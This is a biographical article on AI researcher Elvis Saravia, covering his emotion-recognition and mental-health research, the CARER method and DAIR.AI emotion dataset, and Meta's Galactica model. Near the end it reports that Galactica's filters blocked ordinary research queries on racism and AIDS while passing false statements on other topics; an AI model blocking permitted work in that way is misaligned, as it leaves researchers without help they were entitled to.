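# Elvis Saravia: from emotion-recognition research to DAIR.AI

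## Education in Belize and Taiwan, and first studies of emotion on social media

Elvis Saravia is an artificial intelligence researcher and educator from Belize. He co-founded DAIR.AI, an organisation that publishes guides, courses and newsletters about AI research, and he created the *Prompt Engineering Guide*, a free online manual on how to word instructions for language models. He posts on X as @omarsar0. He trained as a researcher during six years at a university in Taiwan, where he mostly studied how computers can detect what a writer feels from a short public message.

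Saravia studied information technology at the University of Belize from 2004 to 2008, then took a master's degree (2013–2015) and a doctorate (2015–2019) at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu. These dates come from his "about" page, as extracted in *Counterproductive advice and prompt lifecycle* (2026), an online research log. He then worked at the software company Elastic and later at Meta AI, where in 2022 he co-authored Galactica, a language model for science, with eight others. DAIR.AI overlapped with his doctorate and both jobs. PyCon's *Elvis Saravia*, a speaker biography from 2019, describes him as a doctoral candidate and the founder and editor of dair.ai, then a publication about AI research and trends.

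His research is in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language. Within NLP he worked on affective computing, the study of systems that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. When he was a student, researchers usually did such work with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to assign new items to categories. To build one for emotions, a researcher collects messages whose emotion is known and turns each message into features, which are numbers that record details such as which words it contains and how often. A learning algorithm then looks for the weights on those features that best reproduce the labels, and the classifier applies those weights to unlabelled messages.

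Such a program learns only from its labels and features and has no access to anyone's state of mind, so what it learns depends heavily on where the labels come from. Most objections to Saravia's early work on mental health concern the source of the labels.

The large language models (LLMs) that Saravia teaches about today work differently and were not available when he wrote his first papers. An LLM is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next piece of text. The text itself contains the correct predictions, so nobody has to label it. People can use one trained model for many tasks, including sorting messages by emotion.

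### Degrees

Saravia's first degree was a Bachelor of Information Technology. He then worked as a software developer for four years, according to YesPress' *Elvis Saravia*. This machine-written profile calls for some caution because it omits his master's degree and dates his move to East Asia to 2015, two years after he began studying there.

Saravia took his doctorate in the Institute of Information Systems and Applications, part of the College of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to the university's record of his dissertation, *Towards a Unified Framework for Emotion Recognition* (2019). The degree carries the institute's name, and Saravia lists it that way on his own page. Short biographies call it a PhD in NLP, AI or computer science, and the last is a fair description of the field and the faculty. The dissertation is in English and runs to 97 pages. His adviser was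 Yi-Shin Chen, and four other examiners sat on the committee. The keywords in the record are emotion recognition, sentiment analysis, affective computing and text classification. Mental health is not among them, although the bibliography includes both of his papers on that subject.

### Yi-Shin Chen's group and EmoViz

Chen's group is the Intelligent Data Engineering and Applications Laboratory (IDEALab). During Saravia's master's studies, one of its main projects was a method for recognising emotion in social media posts in more than one language. Argueta and Chen (2014) presented an early version at a Dublin workshop in *Multi-Lingual Sentiment Analysis of Social Data Based on Emotion-Bearing Patterns*.

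Two problems motivated the project. First, according to IDEALab, traditional emotion classifiers need a very large number of features, which takes a lot of computation and can make the classifiers less accurate. Second, emotion research often relies on lexicons, which are lists of words that people have already matched to feelings. Researchers have to compile a new lexicon for each language, and lexicons miss the slang, misspellings and new expressions that make up much of what people write on Twitter.

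The group instead drew the clues from the posts themselves. An algorithm represents a large collection of posts as a graph, a network of linked points, and searches it for patterns of wording that carry emotion. To give an invented example, the pattern "so sick of" conveys annoyance whatever words follow it. A classifier then uses the patterns to assign an emotion to a new post. The group called the extraction step unsupervised, meaning that nobody has to mark the patterns beforehand.

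Argueta, Calderon and Chen (2016) described the method in full in the journal *Intelligent Data Analysis*, with experiments on English, Spanish and French tweets. They reported that it adapted to different languages, subject domains and data sets with little supervision. This was a fairly easy test of generality, because all three are European languages that share an alphabet and put spaces between words. The results give little indication of how the method would handle a language such as Chinese, where a program must first decide where each word begins and ends. Saravia did not co-write the article, but it matters to his career because he built his first tools around the group's emotion detection, and his later method, CARER, also extracts emotion patterns from a graph.

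The laboratory also turned its methods into public demonstrations. *EmoTrend*, by Chen, Argueta and Chang, described a website that tracked the world's mood around events. Users chose a period and, optionally, keywords. The system identified events from peaks in the number of messages and links between users, then analysed the sentiment of related tweets and displayed the overall mood. In 2015, Saravia co-authored a similar project, "Analyzing event opinion transition through summarized emotion visualization", led by his fellow student Fernando Calderon.

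EmoViz, also from 2015, was the first of these projects to list Saravia as first author. He presented it in a four-page paper with Argueta and Chen at ASONAM, a conference on social network analysis. Recommendation services, which choose advertisements or products for a user, rely on models of the user's interests. Saravia, Argueta and Chen (2016), in *A visualization tool for interest analysis via emotion detection*, the public description of the code, objected that the output of such models is ambiguous. Somebody who writes about an airline every day may love it or may be waiting for a refund. A model that records only the topic cannot distinguish these cases or detect when enthusiasm turns into irritation. EmoViz therefore displayed interests and emotions together, for users around the world, on an interactive web page.

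Saravia did the research and the system design, while Argueta supplied the emotion detection as a service that the page could call. The system was an early prototype, and Saravia still wanted a larger data set, real-time operation and a connection between the back end and Twitter's own data feed. This suggests that visitors were exploring a stored sample. The description lists targeted advertising, e-commerce and dating sites as services that could benefit.

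### Inferring mental illness from public posts

A year later, the group moved from studying emotion to detecting mental illness, and Saravia co-wrote two papers on the subject for ASONAM 2016. "Subconscious crowdsourcing", with Chun-Hao Chang as first author, proposed a way to collect data for detecting mental disorders on social media. Saravia was first author on MIDAS, short for "Mental illness detection and analysis via social media", which he wrote with Chang, Renaud Jollet De Lorenzo and Chen.

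Crowdsourcing normally means that many people each knowingly do a small piece of work, such as labelling a hundred sentences for a fee. The word "subconscious" suggests instead that people who write online for their own reasons supply research data without meaning to. MIDAS was the part that outsiders could try. Saravia, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *A Visualization Tool for Mental Disorder Detection and Analysis on Social Media*, released it as a web page of charts, and the one addition they planned was a comparison of similar accounts by traits such as age and gender. Their description of the code shows what the tool was for, but it contains no accuracy figures to show how well it worked.

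Data collection deserved its own paper because a shortage of labelled data limits this research. A classifier for bipolar disorder needs examples of people who have it, but clinical records are confidential and recruiting volunteers to fill in questionnaires is slow. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (2014), Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman had presented an alternative that they described as quick and cheap. They studied the language of users who had publicly stated that they had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, bipolar disorder or seasonal affective disorder. This is a form of distant supervision, in which training data is labelled automatically using a clue it contains, here the user's own statement, instead of by human annotators.

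People who announce an illness on social media may not have been diagnosed with it. Some exaggerate or joke, and some have diagnosed themselves from a website. Those who tell the truth are willing to discuss an illness in front of strangers, and they may write differently from patients who keep quiet. The comparison group will also include people who are ill but have never mentioned it or do not know.

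People who truthfully report a diagnosis may have been misdiagnosed. In *Detection of the Prodromal Phase of Bipolar Disorder*, a later study from Chen's group, Huang, Wei and Chen (2017) cited a figure that seven in ten people with bipolar disorder first receive a different diagnosis. This is a good reason to look for early signs on social media, as they proposed, but it also counts against using self-reported diagnoses as training data. If the figure is right, some users who say they have depression actually have bipolar disorder, and a classifier trained on their posts will learn the doctors' mistakes.

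Another problem is that people who announce a diagnosis probably talk about medication, therapists and symptoms more than others do. A classifier could score well by spotting those topics, but it would then find only people who had already disclosed their diagnosis. Words and topics related to mental health had been among the strongest predictors in earlier studies. In *Because... I was told... so much*, Weerasinghe, Morales and Greenstadt (2019) therefore removed tweets about mental illness and measured how different machine learning models performed without them. The models could still make predictions.

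That result strengthens the scientific case by showing that the signal goes beyond open talk of illness, but it also makes the ethical case harder. People who have carefully kept a condition private may still reveal it through ordinary posts about other things. Consenting to publish a tweet does not amount to consenting to a psychiatric inference drawn from a thousand of them. The clinical uses that researchers have in mind are benign, but the same program would work equally well for an insurer or an employer. Nothing suggests that Saravia and his co-authors wanted MIDAS used that way. Still, EmoViz, built in the same laboratory a year earlier, was intended partly for advertisers, so commercial interest in inferences about people's inner lives was not a remote possibility.

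False positives, meaning healthy people whom the program flags as ill, are a separate problem, and better labels would only partly solve it. Suppose that a classifier detects 90 percent of users with a disorder and wrongly flags 5 percent of those without it. In a test with 100 users of each kind, it flags 95 people and is right about 90 of them, which looks excellent. Now run it on 10,000 ordinary users, of whom 1 percent have the disorder. It finds 90 of the 100 who are ill, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Fewer than one in six of the people it picks out has the condition. The classifier has not changed at all; the illness is just much rarer than it was in the test. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic and describe no particular system.)

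How serious this is depends on the use. Coppersmith and colleagues presented their work as a way to enrich the data available to clinicians and researchers. A study of how a disorder shows up in the language of thousands of people can tolerate many errors about individuals if researchers measure and correct for them, but a tool that examines single accounts cannot. The planned comparison of similar accounts places MIDAS closer to such a tool, although a demonstration at an academic conference is still some way from screening patients.

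Chen's group continued this research. *Leveraging Linguistic Characteristics for Bipolar Disorder Recognition with Gender Differences* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined gender, one of the traits listed as future work for MIDAS, and had a co-author from Mackay Memorial Hospital in Taipei. Including a hospital colleague was an improvement because they can judge whether a pattern makes clinical sense, but it does not by itself verify any Twitter user's diagnosis. Saravia was not an author of the group's 2017 or 2019 study, as he had returned to recognising emotion in text for his doctorate.

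## A method for recognising emotion in text

CARER, short for "Contextualized Affect Representations for Emotion Recognition", is the central method of Saravia's doctorate. It turns a tweet into numbers that a classifier can use to identify the writer's emotion. Saravia, Liu and colleagues published the method in *CARER* (2018) at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, and Saravia gave the talk in Brussels. An earlier preprint, *DeepEmo* (Saravia, Liu and Chen, 2018), described a smaller version.

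Like the earlier work in Chen's group, CARER detects patterns of wording instead of relying on a lexicon. One of the paper's examples is a tweet that begins "Tnx mom for waaaaking me two hours early". Even a lexicon that matched "tnx" to "thanks" would probably identify the wrong emotion.

### From tweets to patterns

The method needs many labelled tweets, but emotion datasets with human labels were small at the time. *GoEmotions* (2020) put the largest earlier one at 39,000 examples. Saravia and his co-authors therefore used distant supervision, inferring each tweet's emotion from one of 339 hashtags. A tweet ending in #grief counted as sadness, one ending in #fun as joy and one ending in #pissed as anger. They replaced every hashtag with a placeholder so that a classifier could not use it to identify the emotion.

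To find emotional wording, the team collected more than two million tweets by hashtag and another two million from news accounts, which served as a sample of unemotional English. They turned each collection into a graph in which every word is a point and an arrow runs from each word to the one after it. Each arrow's weight is its frequency divided by that of the most common arrow in the same graph.

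Next, they subtracted the news weights from the emotional ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "of → the" weighs 0.90 in the emotional graph and 0.95 in the news graph, while "love → you" weighs 0.30 and 0.02. The first arrow drops to −0.05 and the second only to 0.28. A threshold then removes the weak arrows, leaving a graph of word pairs more typical of emotional tweets than of news.

Two measurements on this graph divide the words into two groups. Connector words have high eigenvector centrality, meaning they link to many words that are also well linked. One way to compute it is to give every word a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, rescale, and repeat until the scores settle. Words such as "and", "or" and "my" score highest.

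Subject words have a high clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a word's neighbours that are linked to each other. A word with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if three are linked, its coefficient is 0.5. (The published formula also divides by the number of words in the graph, which doesn't change the ranking.) Subject words include "never", "life", "yayyyyy" and "baobei", a Chinese term of affection. The measure does not detect emotion by itself, and it probably favours rare words, because their neighbours are mostly common words, which tend to be linked to each other.

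The program then searches for short sequences that combine the two families, such as two connector words followed by a subject word. It replaces the subject word with a wildcard, which gives patterns like "love you \*", "shut up \*" and "\* on the". The wildcard lets a pattern match a tweet whose subject word never appeared in the training data.

These basic patterns are too loose, because "like \*" fits almost any feeling. To make them more specific, the team used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (52 in this case) so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Ordinary embeddings can place opposites such as "great" and "awful" close together, because both fit in the same sentences. Saravia and colleagues therefore adjusted theirs by training on about ten million tweets with positive or negative emoticons, then grouped a vocabulary of 20,000 words into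 1,500 clusters of related words.

They then kept the patterns whose wildcard stood for a word in one of the clusters. "What a \*" thus became "what a" followed by words such as "day" or "rush". They dropped every pattern that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 476,174.

### Scoring a pattern

Each pattern now needs a score for each emotion. The scheme adapts tf-idf, a standard way of weighting words in document search. For a pattern $p$ and an emotion $e$, the score is

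$$\ln\frac{N_e+1}{f_{p,e}+1}\times\ln\frac{f_{p,e}+1}{F_p+1}$$

where $f_{p,e}$ is how often the pattern occurs in tweets with that emotion, $N_e$ is the number of occurrences of all patterns in those tweets, and $F_p$ is how often the pattern occurs across all emotions.

For example, a pattern might occur 99 times in joy and 999 times across all emotions, while all patterns together occur 99,999 times in joy. Its score for joy would be ln(1000) × ln(0.1), or about −15.9. If its only occurrences were those 99 in joy, the second factor would be ln(1) and the score would be 0. For an emotion with the same total of 99,999 in which the original pattern never occurs, the score would be ln(100,000) × ln(0.001), or about −79.5.

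Scores are never positive, and those nearer zero mark patterns more specific to an emotion. This is easy to misread because zero usually means that a feature has no importance. A pattern found only in joy scores 0 whether it occurs ten or ten thousand times, so the cut-off at ten occurrences matters more than it might seem to.

For each tweet, the program builds a grid with a row for every pattern and a column for every emotion. It feeds the grid into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over it and keeps the strongest responses. Two further layers turn those responses into a probability for each emotion, and the program chooses the most probable one.

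A person can inspect the patterns behind CARER's predictions. For example, CARER labelled "damn what a night" as joy, matching its hashtag, and the authors traced this to "what a" and the words that tend to follow it. One rival system labelled the same text as surprise and another as sadness.

### The tests

The main test used a separate set of 664,462 tweets, also labelled by hashtag, covering eight emotions. The team trained on 90 percent of them and tested on the rest. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of a classifier's detections that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true cases that it finds. The score is 2PR/(P + R) and runs from 0 to 1. For example, a classifier that labels 100 tweets as joyful, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 joyful tweets has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62.

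| Emotion | Tweets | CARER | Word embeddings, same network | DeepMoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 214,454 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Joy | 167,027 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fear | 102,460 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Anger | 102,289 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Surprise | 46,101 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trust | 19,222 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Disgust | 8,934 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Anticipation | 3,975 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
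| Reported average | | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

CARER had the best score on every emotion. The reported averages give more weight to the common emotions. If all eight count equally, CARER's average falls to 0.69, the word-embedding model's to 0.52 and DeepMoji's to 0.38, so CARER's lead over both grows.

In the published results, the eight scores for a network using only the basic patterns imply a weighted average of about 0.58, but the table gives 0.52. The preprint gives the same average with lower scores that do match it, so perhaps the authors updated the scores but not the average. If so, enrichment and the new pattern templates raised the average by about 21 points, not the 27 that the paper reports.

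On six emotions, CARER reached an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.69 for the word-embedding model and 0.63 for DeepMoji.

Saravia and his co-authors concluded that CARER outperformed the state of the art. The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests, mainly because of how they ran the two leading rivals. DeepMoji is a model that other researchers had trained to predict emojis on more than a billion tweets. Saravia's team took the trained model and applied it to their data. Its designers intended it as a starting point for further training on a new task, and a score of zero on anticipation suggests that it had adapted poorly to these labels. (The six-emotion results list 100 rounds of training for DeepMoji, so the team may have handled it differently there.)

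EmoNet, the other competing method, scored 0.52 in the team's reimplementation. Saravia and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that its creators had reported 0.83 on their own tweets. The gap could be due to the creators' larger and better-balanced data, but it could also mean that the reimplementation was not very good.

The comparison with word embeddings is the most convincing. Both models used the same network and the same labelled tweets, so the 14-point difference must come from the input features. Even in this comparison, CARER had an advantage because its patterns came from two million additional tweets collected by hashtag. A smaller set of 187,648 patterns scored only 0.67 with the same network, barely above the word embeddings, so most of the lead seems to depend on the larger set.

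### Do hashtags measure emotion?

A deeper problem with every score in the table is that hashtags supplied the labels for the test tweets as well as the training tweets, so the test measures how well a program guesses a missing hashtag. Somebody who writes "Monday meetings #fun" may be bored, but the correct answer would still be joy, and a classifier that recognised the boredom would be marked wrong.

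Researchers disagree about how accurately hashtags label the emotion in a tweet. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) cites a check in which human judgement matched hashtag labels 93.16 percent of the time. *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* (2017) reports weaker agreement. In that study, 33 students each read 25 tweets and chose one of six emotions for each. Measured against the hashtags, their F1 scores were 0.49 for joy, 0.30 for fear and 0.29 for surprise. A trained classifier scored much higher on these three emotions, at 0.71, 0.55 and 0.49 respectively, but the students did better on sadness.

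Part of the disagreement might be because some students were not native speakers, and because choosing among six emotions is harder than confirming a label someone has already proposed. The 2017 classifier probably did better than the students on fear because it had learned which emotions were common in the data and which phrases tend to accompany a hashtag, not because it understood fear better. CARER's score of 0.79 may also owe a good deal to such patterns.

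Two smaller tests did not rely on hashtags. In the preprint, the team tried the patterns on news headlines from a 2007 competition and got an F1 of 0.48, compared with DeepMoji's published 0.37. The conference paper reports a test on Chinese comments from Facebook pages, labelled with the reaction, such as "angry", that a user had given to the post. CARER averaged 0.70 over four emotions, and a model with standard Chinese word embeddings got 0.62.

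The Chinese result partly answers the doubt about whether the group's approach would work outside European languages, but it is one comparison with one rival. The labels are also flawed, because someone who is angry about a news story can write a sympathetic comment under it. Both tests suggest that the patterns carry some real information about emotion, but the scores are well below 0.79.

### The 2019 dissertation

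In his dissertation, Saravia placed CARER in a broader framework that combined older information-retrieval methods with neural networks. He devoted separate chapters to traditional features, the graph patterns and their enrichment, and added a step to reduce the number of patterns. He argued for the combination partly on the grounds of explainability, flexibility and coverage, which F1 scores do not measure.

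He also had to deal with a change in his field when BERT, a language model from Google, appeared in October 2018, the month the EMNLP conference opened. Saravia covered it under transfer learning, together with ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's first GPT. In transfer learning, a model first learns from a large body of unlabelled text and then applies what it learned to a task with fewer labels. ELMo's word embeddings change with the sentence, so "sick" gets different numbers in "sick of this" and "that trick was sick". With ULMFiT, GPT and BERT, researchers usually continue training the language model itself on the new task.

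Pre-trained models threatened CARER's main selling point because they learn context and slang from raw text, without anyone having to design graphs, templates or scores. According to his abstract, which gives no figures, Saravia evaluated such models and discussed their role in emotion recognition. Later results favoured them. In *DeepEmotex* (2022), a version of BERT trained on about 540,000 tweets reached an F1 of roughly 0.92. That study had only four emotions, which makes the task easier, so the score does not show by how much BERT would have beaten CARER.

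### The public "emotion" dataset

The data from this project has probably reached more people than the method. DAIR.AI publishes a dataset of English Twitter messages called "emotion" through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emotion"* lists two versions, one with 416,809 texts and one with 20,000 already split for training and testing. The dataset is for educational and research use only, and users are asked to cite the CARER paper.

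The public dataset's six labels are anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise, whereas the six-emotion test in the paper included disgust but not love. The eight-emotion set has no love category either, so the public data cannot be a simple selection from it. An archived description, *CARER*, nevertheless describes the public data as the six-emotion variant from the paper. The public labels may come from an older psychological hierarchy of emotion words that other hashtag researchers had used, since they match its top level.

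The texts look odd too. In *Training transformer on text classification*, a republished textbook notebook, all of the first five examples contain "feel" or "feeling". One of them, "i didnt feel humiliated", is labelled sadness. "I am feeling grouchy" is labelled anger, and a sentence about feeling nostalgic is labelled love. The label seems to depend only on the feeling word, regardless of the rest of the sentence, including the "didnt". Hugging Face's *twitter emotions en*, which appears to be a derived copy, has texts of up to 830 characters, far longer than an ordinary tweet, so some of the material may come from elsewhere, such as blogs. The dataset card's sections on how the data was collected and annotated are empty.

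Teachers still use the dataset. The notebook belongs to *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*, a textbook in which readers train a small relative of BERT to detect emotions in tweets, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. Text Classification*. The notebook's text follows the paper in listing disgust among the six emotions, but its output shows love instead. Hugging Face hosts the finished model, which has an accuracy of 0.927. The dataset also appears in the final project of an online course, TechAcademy's *Notebook Explanation*. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a collection of tests for embedding models, includes it as *EmotionClassification*.

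The dataset suits a classroom because it is small, free and quick to train on. But if one feeling word usually determines the label, an accuracy of 0.927 is unimpressive. That score also cannot be compared with CARER's 0.81, which was measured on different data.

There seems to be no published study of this dataset's label errors. The maintainer of one cleaned copy on Hugging Face dealt with duplicates and uneven classes, cutting the large version to 89,754 texts, or 14,959 for each emotion, but this does not correct wrong labels. Researchers have begun to check other emotion datasets with language models. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), an OpenAI model reviewed 240 items from three of them, and its suggestions led to label changes in 62 training examples. A similar check of the DAIR.AI data would be inexpensive.

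### Large language models on the same task

An LLM can now sort messages by emotion without training examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with smaller models trained on labelled data, using ten social-media datasets that covered five languages and four emotions. With every emotion weighted equally, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged an F1 of 0.706 with its reasoning switched off, and the best trained model averaged 0.717.

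The averages mask large differences between datasets. On German Reddit posts, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.85 against the trained model's 0.71. On GoEmotions, which had by far the most training examples (nearly 25,000), it scored 0.56 against 0.78. With that many examples, a trained model can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators, which an LLM has no access to. Those habits do not apply well to other datasets. When Piccolo and colleagues tested the same kind of trained model on datasets other than its own, its average fell to 0.553. CARER's main score was measured in the more favourable situation, with training and test tweets from the same source and labelled by the same method.

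Some messages may have no single correct label. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on GoEmotions with 28 possible labels and found that they did not reproduce the uncertainty in human judgements. A dataset with one label per text, like DAIR.AI's, cannot be used to detect this problem.

Researchers still use Saravia's data to study LLMs. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) uses it, among other texts, to examine how models such as Llama 3.1 represent emotion internally. The ten datasets in the 2026 comparison did not include it, and an LLM might well do worse on it than the textbook's small model. The dataset labels "i didnt feel humiliated" as "sadness", for example, and a model that interpreted the sentence correctly would be unlikely to give that answer.

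## Work at Elastic and Meta AI, and the Galactica model

Saravia held two industry jobs, first at Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, and then at Meta AI. Both combined technical knowledge with teaching and communication. At Meta he also worked on Galactica, a science model whose public demo lasted about three days.

On his "about" page, Saravia gives his title at Meta as technical product marketing manager. He supported PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks; FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory; and Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results. People in such jobs explain technical products to potential users, usually through announcements, tutorials and demonstrations.

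The evidence for his title at Elastic is weaker. An undated profile on the website PrometheusRoot describes him as an education architect who built technical curriculum at Elastic. A copy of his GitHub profile kept by Ecosyste.ms lists Meta but not Elastic.

None of these pages gives dates for the jobs, but other records narrow them down. Saravia was still a doctoral candidate when he spoke at PyCon in 2019. The first Papers with Code newsletter, sent in December 2020, listed an address in his name as the contact. He therefore probably worked at Elastic in 2019 or 2020. He had left Meta by August 2024, when he last edited the GitHub profile.

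### Papers with Code

Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic started the site in 2018. Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that they had wanted to reproduce a paper and could not find its code, so they built a small website to match papers with their code. They thought it fairly trivial and were surprised when it took off.

They then spent a month around Christmas indexing leaderboards by hand. A leaderboard ranks published results on one benchmark, so readers can find the best known score without searching dozens of papers. By February 2019 the site had added more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code, according to Synced's *AI Study Guide* (2019). Volunteers supplied many of the later entries, and several were thanked by name in the first newsletter.

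Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought the company in December 2019 for an undisclosed price, according to MergerLinks (2019). Taylor told Lambert that he and Stojnic liked the PyTorch team and wanted to work with them more closely. The site stayed free. Meta AI announced a checklist for research code in *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adopted it for its submissions that year.

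Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a would-be successor, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July on its page *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, and lists the live leaderboards and the old API as lost. The data is still public, according to Coursera, and Hugging Face added a page of trending papers to fill part of the gap. In 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a revived version that uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards.

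Taylor recalled that his team had seen Hugging Face, its eventual successor, as a competitor and had planned to host models too, but Meta's leadership worried about the legal risk.

### From a website to a language model

Taylor and his colleagues at Papers with Code already used machine learning internally, and they noticed that fewer and fewer models were doing more and more of the tasks. They decided to build a large model themselves. They had agreed to provide Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, with a writing assistant that could suggest a citation on request. They hoped that scientists would eventually ask a model questions instead of using a search engine.

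The result was Galactica, which Taylor, Kardas and colleagues presented that November in *Galactica* (2022). Saravia is the sixth of nine authors. The main text does not describe each author's contribution, and the acknowledgments thank only people outside the author list. Saravia calls himself a co-creator, which is reasonable for an author but does not specify his role. His job title might suggest that he worked more on the release than on the training, but people in such a small team may well have done both. The detailed accounts of the project and its launch come from Taylor.

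### How Galactica worked

Developers trained most language models of the time on huge, largely unfiltered collections of web pages. Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica on a smaller, curated collection of 106 billion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. About 83 percent of the collection came from 48 million papers, and the rest was mainly code, reference works and scientific databases. The collection also included chemical formulas and protein sequences written as text.

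The team trained five versions of Galactica, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Because the text collection was small, the team repeated it for about four and a quarter passes, or 450 billion tokens in total. Galactica's errors on text held back from training kept falling through four passes, although earlier research had suggested that repetition could harm a model. Only the largest version began to overfit, or learn its training text too closely, at the start of the fifth pass.

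Galactica also had special markers for citations. In the training text, the team put each cited paper's title and first author between an opening and a closing marker. The model learned to predict what follows the opening marker as it did any other text, so a user could get a reference by writing a sentence and adding that marker.

Galactica generated each title piece by piece instead of looking it up, so unlike a search engine, which can only return papers in its index, it could produce a title that no one had written. The team had also tried using identification codes in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations, but they made the smaller versions of the model more likely to invent papers.

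A second pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13. Someone answering online might do the arithmetic in their head and just write "34", so the text a model learns from would omit the sum of 136 and the division by four. The team therefore added 21,543 worked problems with the intermediate steps written out between the markers. Some also contained a short program for the arithmetic, but the team did not run such programs in its experiments.

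### Results against the models of 2022

The table gives some of the main results for the largest version.

| Test | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 equations, given their names | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 41.3% | Chinchilla: 35.7% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8% |
| PubMedQA, questions about medical research | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
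| Predicting the reference at a given point in a paper | 36.6% | Best search method: 8.2% |

These scores were strong for 2022, particularly as Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Galactica. In 2024, Taylor told Lambert that models had since almost solved MATH, and he called Galactica "a bronze age model".

Some of the comparisons make Galactica look better than it was, though. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, scored 33.6 percent on MATH. Taylor and colleagues reported this figure but left it out of their abstract. Galactica's training data included PubMedQA's training questions, so that test was closer to its training material than the others were. Chinchilla, from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, did better than Galactica in many school and college subjects, such as high-school biology (80.3 percent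 against 69.4).

The step-by-step markers raised the largest version's score on the MMLU mathematics questions from 35.8 to 41.3 percent, but lowered the scores of the versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. On MATH, the model scored only 16.6 percent with the markers. The 20.4 percent in the abstract came from chain-of-thought prompting, an existing technique in which the prompt includes a few worked examples for the model to imitate.

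The citation scores matter most for what happened next. Galactica easily beat the search methods, including one the team had built with Elasticsearch, the software made by Saravia's former employer. Yet nearly two thirds of its predictions did not match the reference in the original paper. Some of these may have been suitable papers rather than inventions, since several papers could often support the same sentence, but a researcher would still have had to check every reference.

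Taylor and colleagues seem to have known this. They wrote in their limitations section that the model still favoured popular papers and would probably need additions before being used in a finished product. They also called a way to verify its output critical for such uses, but the public demo had none.

### Three days online

Meta opened the demo on 15 November 2022. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced on Twitter that users could type in some text and Galactica would generate a paper with references and formulas (MIT Technology Review, *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online*, 2022).

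Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, made the most specific complaint. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that he asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, though each sounded authoritative. When he asked about estimating 3D human avatars from images, it produced a fictitious paper and code repository and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also produced an abstract for a non-existent paper by Thiemo Alldieck of Google. Black feared that scientists would cite such papers and spread the errors through the literature.

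Others objected to the whole idea. The software engineer Grady Booch called the output "little more than statistical nonsense at scale", and the linguist Emily Bender said that fluent but wrong text was entirely predictable from such a system. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, accused the team of overclaiming, particularly in its use of the word "reasoning", and concluded that Galactica was good only at making up scientific facts. That goes too far, because Galactica wrote two thirds of the equations correctly, although these are of limited help to a scientist who cannot tell which equations are wrong.

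Galactica's content filters also blocked ordinary research subjects. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, requests about racism and AIDS returned a message that they had not passed the filters. The filters blocked these requests because of the words they contained, but let through false statements about permitted subjects.

On 17 November, Papers with Code announced that it had paused the demo. Its statement, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), thanked users for their feedback and gave no reason for the pause. The models remained available, and the model card by Meta AI (2022) lists researchers as the main intended users.

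LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". He also argued that, despite years of worry, large-scale misuse of language models had mostly not happened. Every Galactica output had carried a warning that it might be unreliable.

The charge of misuse fits some of the prompts, such as one user's request for a report on the benefits of eating crushed glass, but not Black's test. He asked a technical question in his own field, much as LeCun's announcement had invited people to do. The warning does not fully answer his criticism either. Readers who see it know that some references may be false but not which ones, and it is lost when someone copies the text into another document.

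### Taylor's later explanations

Taylor has revisited the launch several times, and his explanation has changed. A year later, in remarks quoted by Willison (2023), he conceded that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to respond to people. The team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask so that it could use their questions in later training. Taylor complained that journalists had tested the model outside its domain, but added that the team should have known better.

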